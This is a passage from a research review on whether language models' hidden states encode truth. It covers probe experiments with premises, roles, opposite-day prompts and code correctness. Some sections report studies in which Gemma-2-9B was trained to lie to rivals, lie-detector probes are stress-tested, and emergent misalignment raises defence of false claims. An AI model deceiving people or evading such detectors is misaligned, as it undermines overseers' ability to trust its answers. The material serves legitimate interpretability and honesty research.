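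Fouilhé and colleagues saw a similar late separation for false capitals. In every model family, the stored answer and the false answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several examples of an unknown arithmetic operation or an invented vocabulary and corrupted just one example. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average. When the corrupted example made Qwen3-4B get a sum wrong, the model had used the corrupted operation 81% of the time. It is hard to argue that following the false pattern was the task, because most of the examples supported the right rule.

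Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed the model's confidence in either one only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues traced the errors to two sets of attention heads. Some in the early and middle layers give too much weight to examples in certain positions, and some in the late layers support the right operation less when a corrupted example is present. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

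Late layers can also suppress a right answer when the prompt contains nothing false. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models counting characters. Probes could read the right count from the hidden states, but later layers made that answer less likely, mostly because of the MLP in the final layer. A drop in the right answer's probability near the end of a network therefore does not by itself show that the context caused it. Experiments like those on GPT-J and Gemma provide stronger evidence, because switching off particular heads weakened the effect of the false pattern.

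## How preceding sentences change what a truth probe reads

The experiments on false patterns did not show whether context only overrides correctness or also changes what counts as true for the model. A truth probe can help distinguish these possibilities, because preceding sentences should change its reading of a statement only in the second case.

Most early studies of truth directions probed single sentences without preceding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put related sentences before the probed one. Each prompt starts with a school science question from the EntailmentBank dataset, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or in June. Premises follow, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, each marked as correct. The last line calls one of the two answers correct or incorrect, and the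 probe reads the hidden state at that word. Schouten and colleagues combined the scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions into one reading between 0 and 1, where a high reading means the probe classifies the answer as true.

They then varied the premises in each prompt, affirming them in one version and marking them as incorrect in another. In the other versions, they swapped the premises for unrelated sentences, replaced their letters with random ones, or removed them.

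### Affirming and denying a premise

The table shows the average readings of two probes on Llama-2-7B, a base model. One probe was trained on prompts without premises, and the other on prompts with affirmed premises.

| Prompt | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, premises affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Right answer, premises denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
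| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer, premises denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer, premises affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The readings clearly depend on the premises, even for a probe trained without them. But the difference between 0.78 and 0.24 overstates their effect. In this dataset the premises always support the right answer and contradict the wrong one, so some of the difference may come from the model's prior knowledge. The 0.50 for prompts without premises appears to be an average over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't mean the probe failed to distinguish them.

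Comparing affirmed premises with denied ones is more informative, because the question and the answer stay the same. The premises are true, so denying them puts false statements in the prompt. This lowered the first probe's reading for right answers by 19 points and raised its reading for wrong answers by 17, which shrank the gap between them from 54 points to 18. Right answers still got higher readings than wrong ones.

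This result falls between pure override and a change in what counts as true, because the context changed the readings but the probe still favoured the right answer on average. The test was also mild. Denying that New York is in the northern hemisphere removes a reason to answer "December" but gives little reason to answer "June". A passage that argued for June might have moved the readings further.

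Schouten and colleagues also looked for layers where a probe could tell right answers from wrong ones but ignored the premises, but there didn't seem to be any. In GPT-J, by contrast, Halawi and colleagues found early layers whose provisional answers were about equally accurate after right and wrong examples. The results are compatible because premises bear logically on the answer, while examples about other texts don't. But Schouten's probes provide no evidence that Llama-2-7B first evaluates an answer without the context and only later takes the context into account.

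### Four kinds of inconsistency

A probe's reading should change only if the premise gives a reason for it to change. Schouten and colleagues therefore defined four errors and measured each as a multiple of the premise effect, which is how far the reading moves when affirmed premises are present. The scores below are for the probe trained without premises.

- **Scrambled premises change the reading (1.04).** Random letters say nothing about the answer, so the reading should be the same as with no premises.
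- **Unrelated premises change the reading (0.90).** A true sentence on another point should also make little difference.
- **A denied premise still pushes the reading the way an affirmed one does (0.21).** This is an error if the model takes the prompt at its word.
- **Affirmed and denied premises lead to different readings (1.36).** This is an error if the model relies on its own view of the premise and ignores what the prompt says about it.

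A probe that responds to premises must make at least one of the two errors about denial, because they rest on opposite assumptions about how to treat the prompt. The scores of 0.21 and 1.36 suggest the probe's readings mostly follow the claims in the prompt.

Random letters moved the reading about as far as a relevant premise did, which is evidence against the idea that the probe measures a belief. However, the score doesn't account for the direction of movement. Relevant premises mostly moved the readings in the right direction, and the probe reached 93% accuracy. The format may also explain part of the effect, since this probe was not trained on lines of the form "The statement … is correct". For the probe trained with premises, the scores fell to 0.52 for scrambled premises and 0.58 for unrelated ones, so an irrelevant premise still moved the reading more than half as far as a relevant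 one. The larger Llama-2-13B was not consistently better.

The result was stranger on a second dataset, SNLI. Its premises describe a picture that the model can't see, and its hypotheses make further claims about the picture, such as that the children in it are wet. For claims that followed from the description, the probe's average reading was almost the same whether the prompt presented the description as correct (0.67) or incorrect (0.71). Schouten and colleagues attribute some of this to a known flaw in the dataset, that the label can often be guessed from the claim alone. The probe might also respond to how well a claim matches the description, even when the description is presented as incorrect, in which case it would be measuring something closer to fit than truth.

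Post-training also seems to affect the readings. In the late layers of OLMo-7B, whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise changed the readings more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. But the Llama-2 results come from base models, so next-token pretraining is enough to make the readings depend on context.

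### Moving a premise inside the model

The probe's readings could depend on the premises even if the model did not use the truth direction. To test whether the model uses it, Schouten and colleagues changed the hidden states of Llama-2-13B instead of the prompt. While the model processed a premise marked as correct, they pushed the hidden states at "correct" and at the full stop towards the false side of the direction, in layers 8 to 14. They did not change the hidden states at the answer, where they took the probe's reading.

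Pushing the premises along the probe's direction lowered readings for answers the premises supported and raised them for answers they contradicted. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points. The model seems to combine the premise's position along that direction with the relation between the two statements. If the push had simply carried over to the answer, readings for both kinds of answer would have moved the same way.

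This is some of the better evidence that a truth direction affects a network's computation, so it bears on what Herrmann and Levinstein call use. However, the experiment measured the effect on another probe reading, not on the model's written answer, and a shift of ten points doesn't rule out other ways a premise could affect that answer.

### How context turns and stretches the direction

Context might also change the truth direction itself, so that a probe trained without context reads the wrong direction when context is present. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, they told the model to write an answer supporting it and, in a separate prompt, an answer refuting it, so that one answer was true and the other false. Their truth vector is the hidden state just before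 the true answer minus the hidden state just before the false one. They then added a passage to the prompts, computed the vector again, and compared the two vectors.

In early layers the vectors were nearly at right angles, meaning they were almost unrelated. The angle dropped sharply in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it usually stayed level. The main exceptions were passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge and passages used to check political claims. For these, the angle grew again in the late layers of three models.

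Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge consistently turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random text. So agreeing passages often turned the vector no more than random text did. Similarly, scrambled premises moved Schouten and colleagues' probe about as far as relevant ones did.

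A passage usually lengthened the vector, moving the states for true and false answers further apart, but contradicting passages generally did not lengthen it the most. In Llama, the ratio of the vector's length with a passage to its length without one was 1.20 for contradicting passages and 1.34 for agreeing ones. Contradicting passages hardly changed the length in Mistral and Qwen3-4B, where the ratio was 0.98. SmolLM3-3B was the only model with a higher ratio for contradicting passages, at 1.26 compared with 1.16 for agreeing ones.

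These measurements reveal less about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. Swapping the true and false labels would reverse both vectors but leave the angle between them and the ratio of their sizes unchanged. The experiment measures how a passage changes the difference between the model's state when it is about to support a claim and its state when it is about to refute it. That difference may partly reflect whether the model represents the claim as true, but the angle can't show whether a false passage moved a false claim to the true side.

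Adarsh and colleagues also steered the models along an average truth vector, which does depend on the labels. With a passage in the prompt, this switched the answer in every test case in three of the models. In Qwen3-4B, it switched 11% to 100% of answers depending on the dataset, with the lowest share for contradicting passages. The average direction can therefore control an answer. But if most claims in a dataset are true, such an average is largely a direction for "yes". The angles and ratios were also only weakly or inconsistently related to the probabilities of the models' answers.

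### Answers that rest on a passage

Training a probe on fact and testing it on fit compares the two more directly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with tasks where the answer depends on a text in the prompt. Two tasks involved answering questions about a passage, and the third involved telling accurate summaries of news articles from ones with invented content.

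The probes generalized to all three tasks, usually doing better when the prompt included worked examples. A direction learned from stored facts can therefore help show whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. Bao and colleagues stress that agreeing with the text is different from being true, since an answer can faithfully follow a false passage.

Their tests don't separate the two standards, however. An answer supported by an ordinary science passage is usually also true, so a probe that used only the model's stored facts could still do well. The news summaries are a better test, because a model is less likely to have learned the details of a particular article. But the accurate summaries came from one dataset and the inaccurate ones from another, so they may also differ in style. Passages with false content would have been more revealing, but Bao and colleagues didn't include any.

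Bao and colleagues tested their probes on multiple-choice questions that came after either five correctly answered questions or two answered correctly and then three answered wrongly. The probes did almost equally well in both cases. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data did not show whether a truth signal means "this statement is false" or "this text is unreliable", because every statement in a false text was random. In the multiple-choice prompts, a right answer could follow three wrong ones, and the probes still classified it by its own correctness. That favours the first meaning, at least at layer 12, where Bao and colleagues placed the probes. It also fits the override account.

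A control experiment links the truth direction to training rather than to the probes themselves. When Bao and colleagues gave the network random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained network.

The choice of model also matters for Schouten and colleagues' results. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues' probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones for all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some of the inconsistency in Llama-2-7B's readings may therefore come from the model's weakness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but this problem disappeared in the middle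 layers.

### A direction for unsupported claims

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that marks claims a source doesn't support. They gave a model a news article followed by a summary whose last sentence either was faithful to the article or contained an invented detail. A linear probe read the model's hidden state at the final full stop. The probed model didn't have to be the one that wrote the summary.

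The probe reached an F1 score of 0.99 on one set of news articles and 0.97 on another, and it lost little accuracy when trained on one set and tested on the other. Measures such as word overlap did worse, especially on a new set. The probe's scores may be inflated, because a language model wrote the invented details on request, and a probe could detect traces of that request.

A third, harder dataset consists of short stories whose last sentence may contradict something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-27B. O'Neill and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-9B, without labels, for two more rounds of next-token prediction on 1,000 stories with consistent endings. A new probe on its hidden states scored 0.89. This fits the argument from the training objective, since practice at predicting coherent text made coherence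 easier to read from the hidden states. The model may also have learned the style of the consistent endings, which could raise the probe's score even if coherence itself were no easier to read.

Steering showed that the direction affects what a model writes, but also that it reflects more than whether a source supports the text. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed Gemma-2-2B strongly towards "unsupported", 86% of its summaries had unsupported content. A strong push the other way reduced this to 35%, but 84% of the summaries were then repetitive. Across a million passages of ordinary text, those with the lowest probe scores were full of repeated phrases. So the direction partly separates new material from repetition. A model that only repeats its source will rarely add anything unsupported, even if it hasn't checked any claims.

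### Does one direction serve both fact and fit?

O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare their direction with one for factual truth, and the "single direction of truth" in their title refers only to whether a source supports the text. Support is also narrower than coherence with context. An invented detail in a news summary lacks the source's support but can still be a likely continuation, and these details were generated with a prompt for sentences that seemed relevant.

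The transfer that Bao and colleagues observed suggests that factual truth and support by a passage share something, though not necessarily everything. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has several truth directions at once, some general and some specific to one domain, which would explain why probes transfer well in some cases and fail in others. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two kinds. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first general direction classified statements with 85% to 100% accuracy, depending on the domain. After the researchers removed the shared directions, they could still find others that worked well in one domain and hardly better than chance elsewhere.

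In the fiction domain, probes trained on facts about the world also worked on statements like the claim that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is true in the novel but false of the world. The shared direction therefore can't simply represent agreement with the world. It might represent agreement with whatever account the statement belongs to, and a passage in the prompt could then supply that account. But the models knew these novels from training, so this is still a test of stored knowledge.

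To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same probe on true and false statements, each preceded by a passage that supports or contradicts it. A false passage wouldn't change the readings of a probe that measured only facts, while a probe that measured only fit would give a false statement a high reading whenever the passage supported it. Schouten and colleagues' experiment with denied premises comes closest to this test, and its readings depended on both facts and fit. The scores for random text complicate this result because a probe can respond to context without responding to its meaning.

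### Contradictions within a story

The other half of the claim about next-token prediction is that training teaches models to represent what fits the context. If so, a model should detect when a text contradicts itself. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. In one story, Mary is a vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger. The other version of each story keeps the later sentence but changes an earlier passage to remove the contradiction.

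All six models assigned the later sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story. The researchers then trained probes to tell the two versions apart, using the hidden state at the end of either that sentence or the story. The table shows the probes' accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Model | At the contradiction | At the end of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 66.7% |
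| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8% | 81.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 62.5% |

The hidden states carry a signal of the contradiction where it occurs, but that signal is much weaker by the end of the story. It is still well above chance in the two largest models. It may be almost gone in the smallest ones, though with only 50 stories, 60% accuracy is hard to distinguish from guessing.

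De Langis and colleagues point out that even when the signal at the last token is weak, the information may remain in the hidden state at the contradiction, where attention heads can still reach it. The training objective gives a reason to expect a weak signal at the last token. Little is left to predict at the end of a story, so carrying the information that far would do little to reduce the loss. The same is true of information about the irrelevant squares in Rofin and colleagues' Othello network.

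Another possibility is that the probes detected that the sentence was unexpected, without detecting a contradiction. De Langis and colleagues raise this possibility, and they can't rule it out with the stories they used. This is a serious problem for a claim that models understand stories, but it matters less for the claim that models learn what fits the context, because an unexpected sentence is by definition an unlikely continuation.

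The models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as someone putting on faded jeans for a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait, as Mary did. Human readers spent about as long on both kinds of sentence. General knowledge of restaurants helps to detect the clash with the setting, at least partly, whereas Mary's diet is stated only in the story. The models therefore seem to rely on stored knowledge even in tests of whether a story is consistent. The usual worry is the opposite, that models follow the context and neglect stored knowledge.

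The signal also had little effect on how most of the models rated the stories. On a coherence scale of 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the consistent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61, although a probe distinguished them at the contradiction with 80% accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings separated the stories best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. All six models had undergone post-training, so their ratings may reflect a learned tendency to score generously as well as a failure to use the information in their hidden states.

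## How roles and instructions reverse a truth probe

Denying a true premise narrowed the gap between a truth probe's scores for right and wrong answers, but right answers still scored higher. In some other contexts, the probe scores wrong answers above right ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned open model from Google.

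The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. General questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation. The researchers supplied "yes" and "no" in turn as the model's reply to each question and recorded the hidden state at that token. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing. Supplying both replies shows how the probe scores even the answer the model wouldn't have given.

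They summarised the readings for a set of questions in a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. A question adds 3 to the margin if the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

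### Opposite day

The first test used a short scripted prompt in which the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Playing along, the model replies that it isn't opposite day and that it will answer normally. Two example questions follow, and in one the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun.

Without this prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to the held-out science questions. The announcement alone weakened the separation a good deal, and after the examples the probe ranked the non-factual answers above the factual ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

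Gemma's own accuracy on the general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8% during the game, as the game requires. This gave Lampinen and colleagues a reason to doubt their probe. Post-training encourages factual answers, so in ordinary use the factual answer is also the one the model should give. A probe trained only on ordinary questions might detect which answer the model should give rather than which answer is factual. Such a probe would reverse when the game changes what the model should say, regardless of how the model represents the facts.

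The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelled the answers in both versions by the facts. A probe that tracked the expected answer would get every opposite-day example wrong, so the new probe had to use a direction that matched the facts even when the instruction changed. They used this probe for the conversations that followed.

### What still reversed

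One conversation, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote for the experiment, the assistant starts by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as though it had and then asked their questions.

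The retrained probe's margin on general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but it became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
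| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the better evidence, and the researchers chose it because its answers should be less ambiguous. To score a question like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), they had to count "no" as the factual answer, and people disagree about that.

The probe reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's side only where Gemma's replies made this necessary, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying someone else's words. The pattern was also fairly stable across the layers where a probe could detect factuality at all. Similar reversals appeared with contrast-consistent search, a method that finds truth directions without labels.

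### The reading changes with the part the model plays

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma is playing. A gradual build-up of false statements in the context can't easily explain this, because nearly all of the text stays the same from one turn to the next.

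Lampinen and colleagues also added one more exchange to the chakra conversation. The user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the scripted reply criticises them. This reversed a good part of the drop in the margin on chakra questions, but didn't bring it above zero. The margin on general questions fell, which the researchers hadn't expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. So the probe doesn't simply measure how accurate the model's answers are.

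Explicit fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. In two further prompts, the user asks for a story and the model writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. A good predictor of text might behave like this, since someone who asks a factual question after reading a story usually wants an answer about the real world.

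The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models also follow swapped labels more readily, so a greater ability to use context may explain both results. The 4-billion version may process long conversations too poorly to be affected by them.

The probe reads the hidden state at an answer the researchers supplied, so these results can't show whether Gemma uses the probe's direction when it chooses an answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the hidden state just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, this steering made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended, so the effect of steering doesn't always reverse when the probe does.

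### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit the view that the model is playing a role, which they take from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Shanahan also worked on the probe study. On this view, a base model maintains a distribution over possible characters instead of committing to one, and narrows that distribution as the conversation continues, as in the mixture formula for latent sources.

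Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. It only produced answers consistent with its earlier ones and never chose an object at the start.

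Shanahan and colleagues also explain factual answers as role play. A chatbot playing a knowledgeable assistant says that the capital of France is Paris because such a character would say so, and because the training text often states this where accuracy matters. If its training ended before the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as the current champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing someone with the knowledge of 2018. They don't think it literally believes the claim, and they hold that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own.

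The role-play account from Shanahan and colleagues doesn't require the strong version of the claim, because a model needs stored facts to play a well-informed character convincingly. They also take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so their account doesn't determine what a truth probe should detect. An actor who plays a flat-earther still knows that the Earth is round. If models were like that, a probe for the model's own knowledge would give the same results while the model played a flat-earther. The retrained probe's results changed, so either it was detecting the character's view or the model's own representation of the facts had changed.

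Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such changes as changes of belief in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their positions before and after long interactions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts. When a task required GPT-5 to choose an action that implied a position, its choice also changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. Masking the sentences most relevant to the political questions had no consistent effect, which the researchers took as a sign that the general framing mattered more than particular facts.

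These results are compatible with either view. Most of the questions have no factual answer, and Geng and colleagues measured only the models' statements and behavior. A model that had started playing a different character would produce the same shifts.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, define belief more precisely, as the probability a model gives to a latent concept such as a personality. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers from one personality, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. Their formula is

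log odds of the personality = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the model's initial log odds and N is the number of examples. The numbers γ and α determine how much the examples count, and each example adds less than the one before. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The model then answers in character 12% of the time after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. Small changes in context can therefore have a large effect near the halfway point and little effect elsewhere. With the four constants fitted to the data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities on held-out data.

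The belief in this formula is about which personality is speaking, so the formula describes how role-play develops and conflicts with the role-play view much less than the word "belief" suggests. It also doesn't show whether the model's representation of facts changes with the role, because there is no right answer to whether one agrees with a psychopath's statement about himself.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries thought that an aether transmits light. They compared false claims that the figure's contemporaries believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. In some tests they assigned the role through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and in others through a series of biographical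 facts or fine-tuning.

The model played the characters well, but its scores on a truth probe barely changed. For all 15 characters, prompting raised the scores of claims the character believed relative to claims the character would have rejected, but both kinds of claim stayed close together near the false end. Fine-tuning on answers in character raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When told that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models defended only 14.2% of those beliefs. They often retracted a claim while still speaking as the character.

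Some training had a deeper effect. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, which is known as emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, probe readings for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended 56% of false claims when challenged. A longer form of character training produced intermediate probe readings and a similar tendency to defend the character's beliefs.

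So a truth probe's output doesn't always change to match the role a model is given. It is unclear why it did in the chakra conversation but not with Darwin's system prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements they probed in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues presented theirs as the model's answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same when they rescored the statements as the model's own. Other possible explanations include differences in the model, the questions and the content of the context.

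### When the true answer is also the prescribed one

A probe's reversal may reflect how the researchers trained the probe more than it reflects the model. Jayabahu (2026) argued this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which the system prompt states a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

On every ally trial, the true answer is also the answer the game prescribes. A probe trained only on ally trials would get the same labels whichever of the two the researcher meant it to detect, so those labels can't determine which one it learns. Testing it on more ally trials can't show which one it learned either.

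On every rival trial, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true one. Each pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for truth, it ranks incorrectly for the prescribed answer, so

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores close to 0 for truth therefore predicts the prescribed answer very well, and its low score doesn't show that the model's hidden states no longer encode the truth. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the last layer, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second set of probes had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that a linear probe could still read the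 true answer from the hidden states.

The ambiguity can also make two good probes give nearly opposite results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. He trained one probe on ally trials under the wording being tested, and another on ally trials under a reference wording, which he then kept fixed. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A researcher with only the first probe might conclude that the model had reversed its representation of truth, while one with only the second would see no reversal.

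Keeping one probe fixed does not always solve the problem. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both kinds of trial and tested it on a version of the game where the model had to infer the secret. For one model, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a probe retrained on the new version reached 1.000.

The most serious limit is that the prompt in the main game contains the fact, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the "1" in the access-flag sentence rather than a judgement about what is true. In another version, the model must infer the fact from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. The probe then did no better than chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and later reached 1.000, whereas it could detect a stated fact by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably in this version, so the main result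 remains untested for inferred facts.

Jayabahu also found little sign that the lying model uses the direction. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers tested.

The same confusion affects probes for ordinary facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of probe from earlier work on cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks Llama 3.3 70B for a sum and tells it to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.070, meaning it nearly always scored the wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction higher than the right answer that didn't.

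Likelihood had much less influence on this probe. In another test, earlier examples and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers made the false answer more likely than the true one. The probe still separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.982. If it had measured only which answer was the likely continuation, it should have ranked the false answers above the true ones. Some other probes did poorly on this test, including one with an AUROC of 0.399, so the result depends on which truth direction a researcher finds.

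### Which reversals the objection explains

Jayabahu's objection applies fully to the first opposite-day results, including those for ethics and for Qwen, because every training example for those probes came from a setting where the model should give the true or ethical answer. Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe because they had recognised this problem themselves.

It doesn't apply in the same form to the conversations about chakras and consciousness, because the opposite-day examples in the training data break the perfect agreement between true and prescribed answers. Retraining between conditions can't explain the reversals either, because the researchers used one fixed probe before and after each conversation.

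A narrower version of the objection remains. The added examples separate what is true from what the model should say, but not from what the character believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. In the chakra conversation, the character's beliefs differ from the truth. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs could pass all the tests on general questions and opposite-day prompts and then reverse on chakras. The stable readings for general questions don't rule this out, because the character still gets 95% of those right.

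If that is what happened, context changed what counts as true for the character, and the model may still represent the actual facts in some other direction. von Klinski and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They trained a probe partly on questions where the system prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly, much as Lampinen and colleagues did. They then gave the model roles such as a staunch flat-earther or a medieval physician, and supplied both true and false answers under the same role. The probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model that had reversed on chakras.

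Asking a model to play a character with false beliefs is therefore not enough to reverse a well-trained probe. But these tests asked only one question after a one-line role description, and the probe read the end of a full sentence instead of a bare "yes" or "no". The result might differ in a long conversation where the model has already asserted the false claims many times, and von Klinski and colleagues leave that for later work.

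A more decisive test could build on Jayabahu's remedy. Researchers could take several long conversations in which the character holds false views, label the answers by the facts, train a probe on them, and test it on the chakra conversation. If the probe ranked the true answers higher, the model would still have a usable record of the facts, and the role would be overriding that record. Failure would be harder to interpret, as with any probe.

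## Evidence that hidden states record whether an answer is correct

Most of the probes described so far classified short factual statements. Researchers have also tested probes on programming tasks and exam questions, which often require more than recalling one fact. Some of these probes read the hidden state after an answer, so they can compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Others read it before the model has written anything, so they can only predict whether the model will succeed. A good score counts against the strong version of the claim, that models don't represent correctness, only if the probe isn't detecting something simpler, such as familiar wording or an easy question.

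### Right and wrong programs for the same task

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. One candidate program wrongly uses the odd positions, yet CodeLlama 7B gives it a higher probability than a correct program.

To see whether hidden states separate such programs better than probabilities do, they gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a correct and an incorrect program for each of a few dozen tasks. For each pair, they subtracted one program's final hidden state from the other's, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. They used the labels to determine which end of the direction meant "correct". To test it, they gave each model four programs for a new task, only one of them correct, and picked the one that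 scored highest along the direction.

On hard tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, this method found the right program 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. Asking the models to rate each program worked at most 41% of the time, and picking the program the model gave the highest probability worked only 5% to 6% of the time.

The direction therefore can't simply measure how likely a program is. But the 5% score also points to a flaw in the test. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so something made the right programs look unlikely. Each right program was the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the wrong ones, and a language model may well assign higher probability to code written by language models. A direction that detected whether a language model wrote a program could then find the right one without any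 information about correctness.

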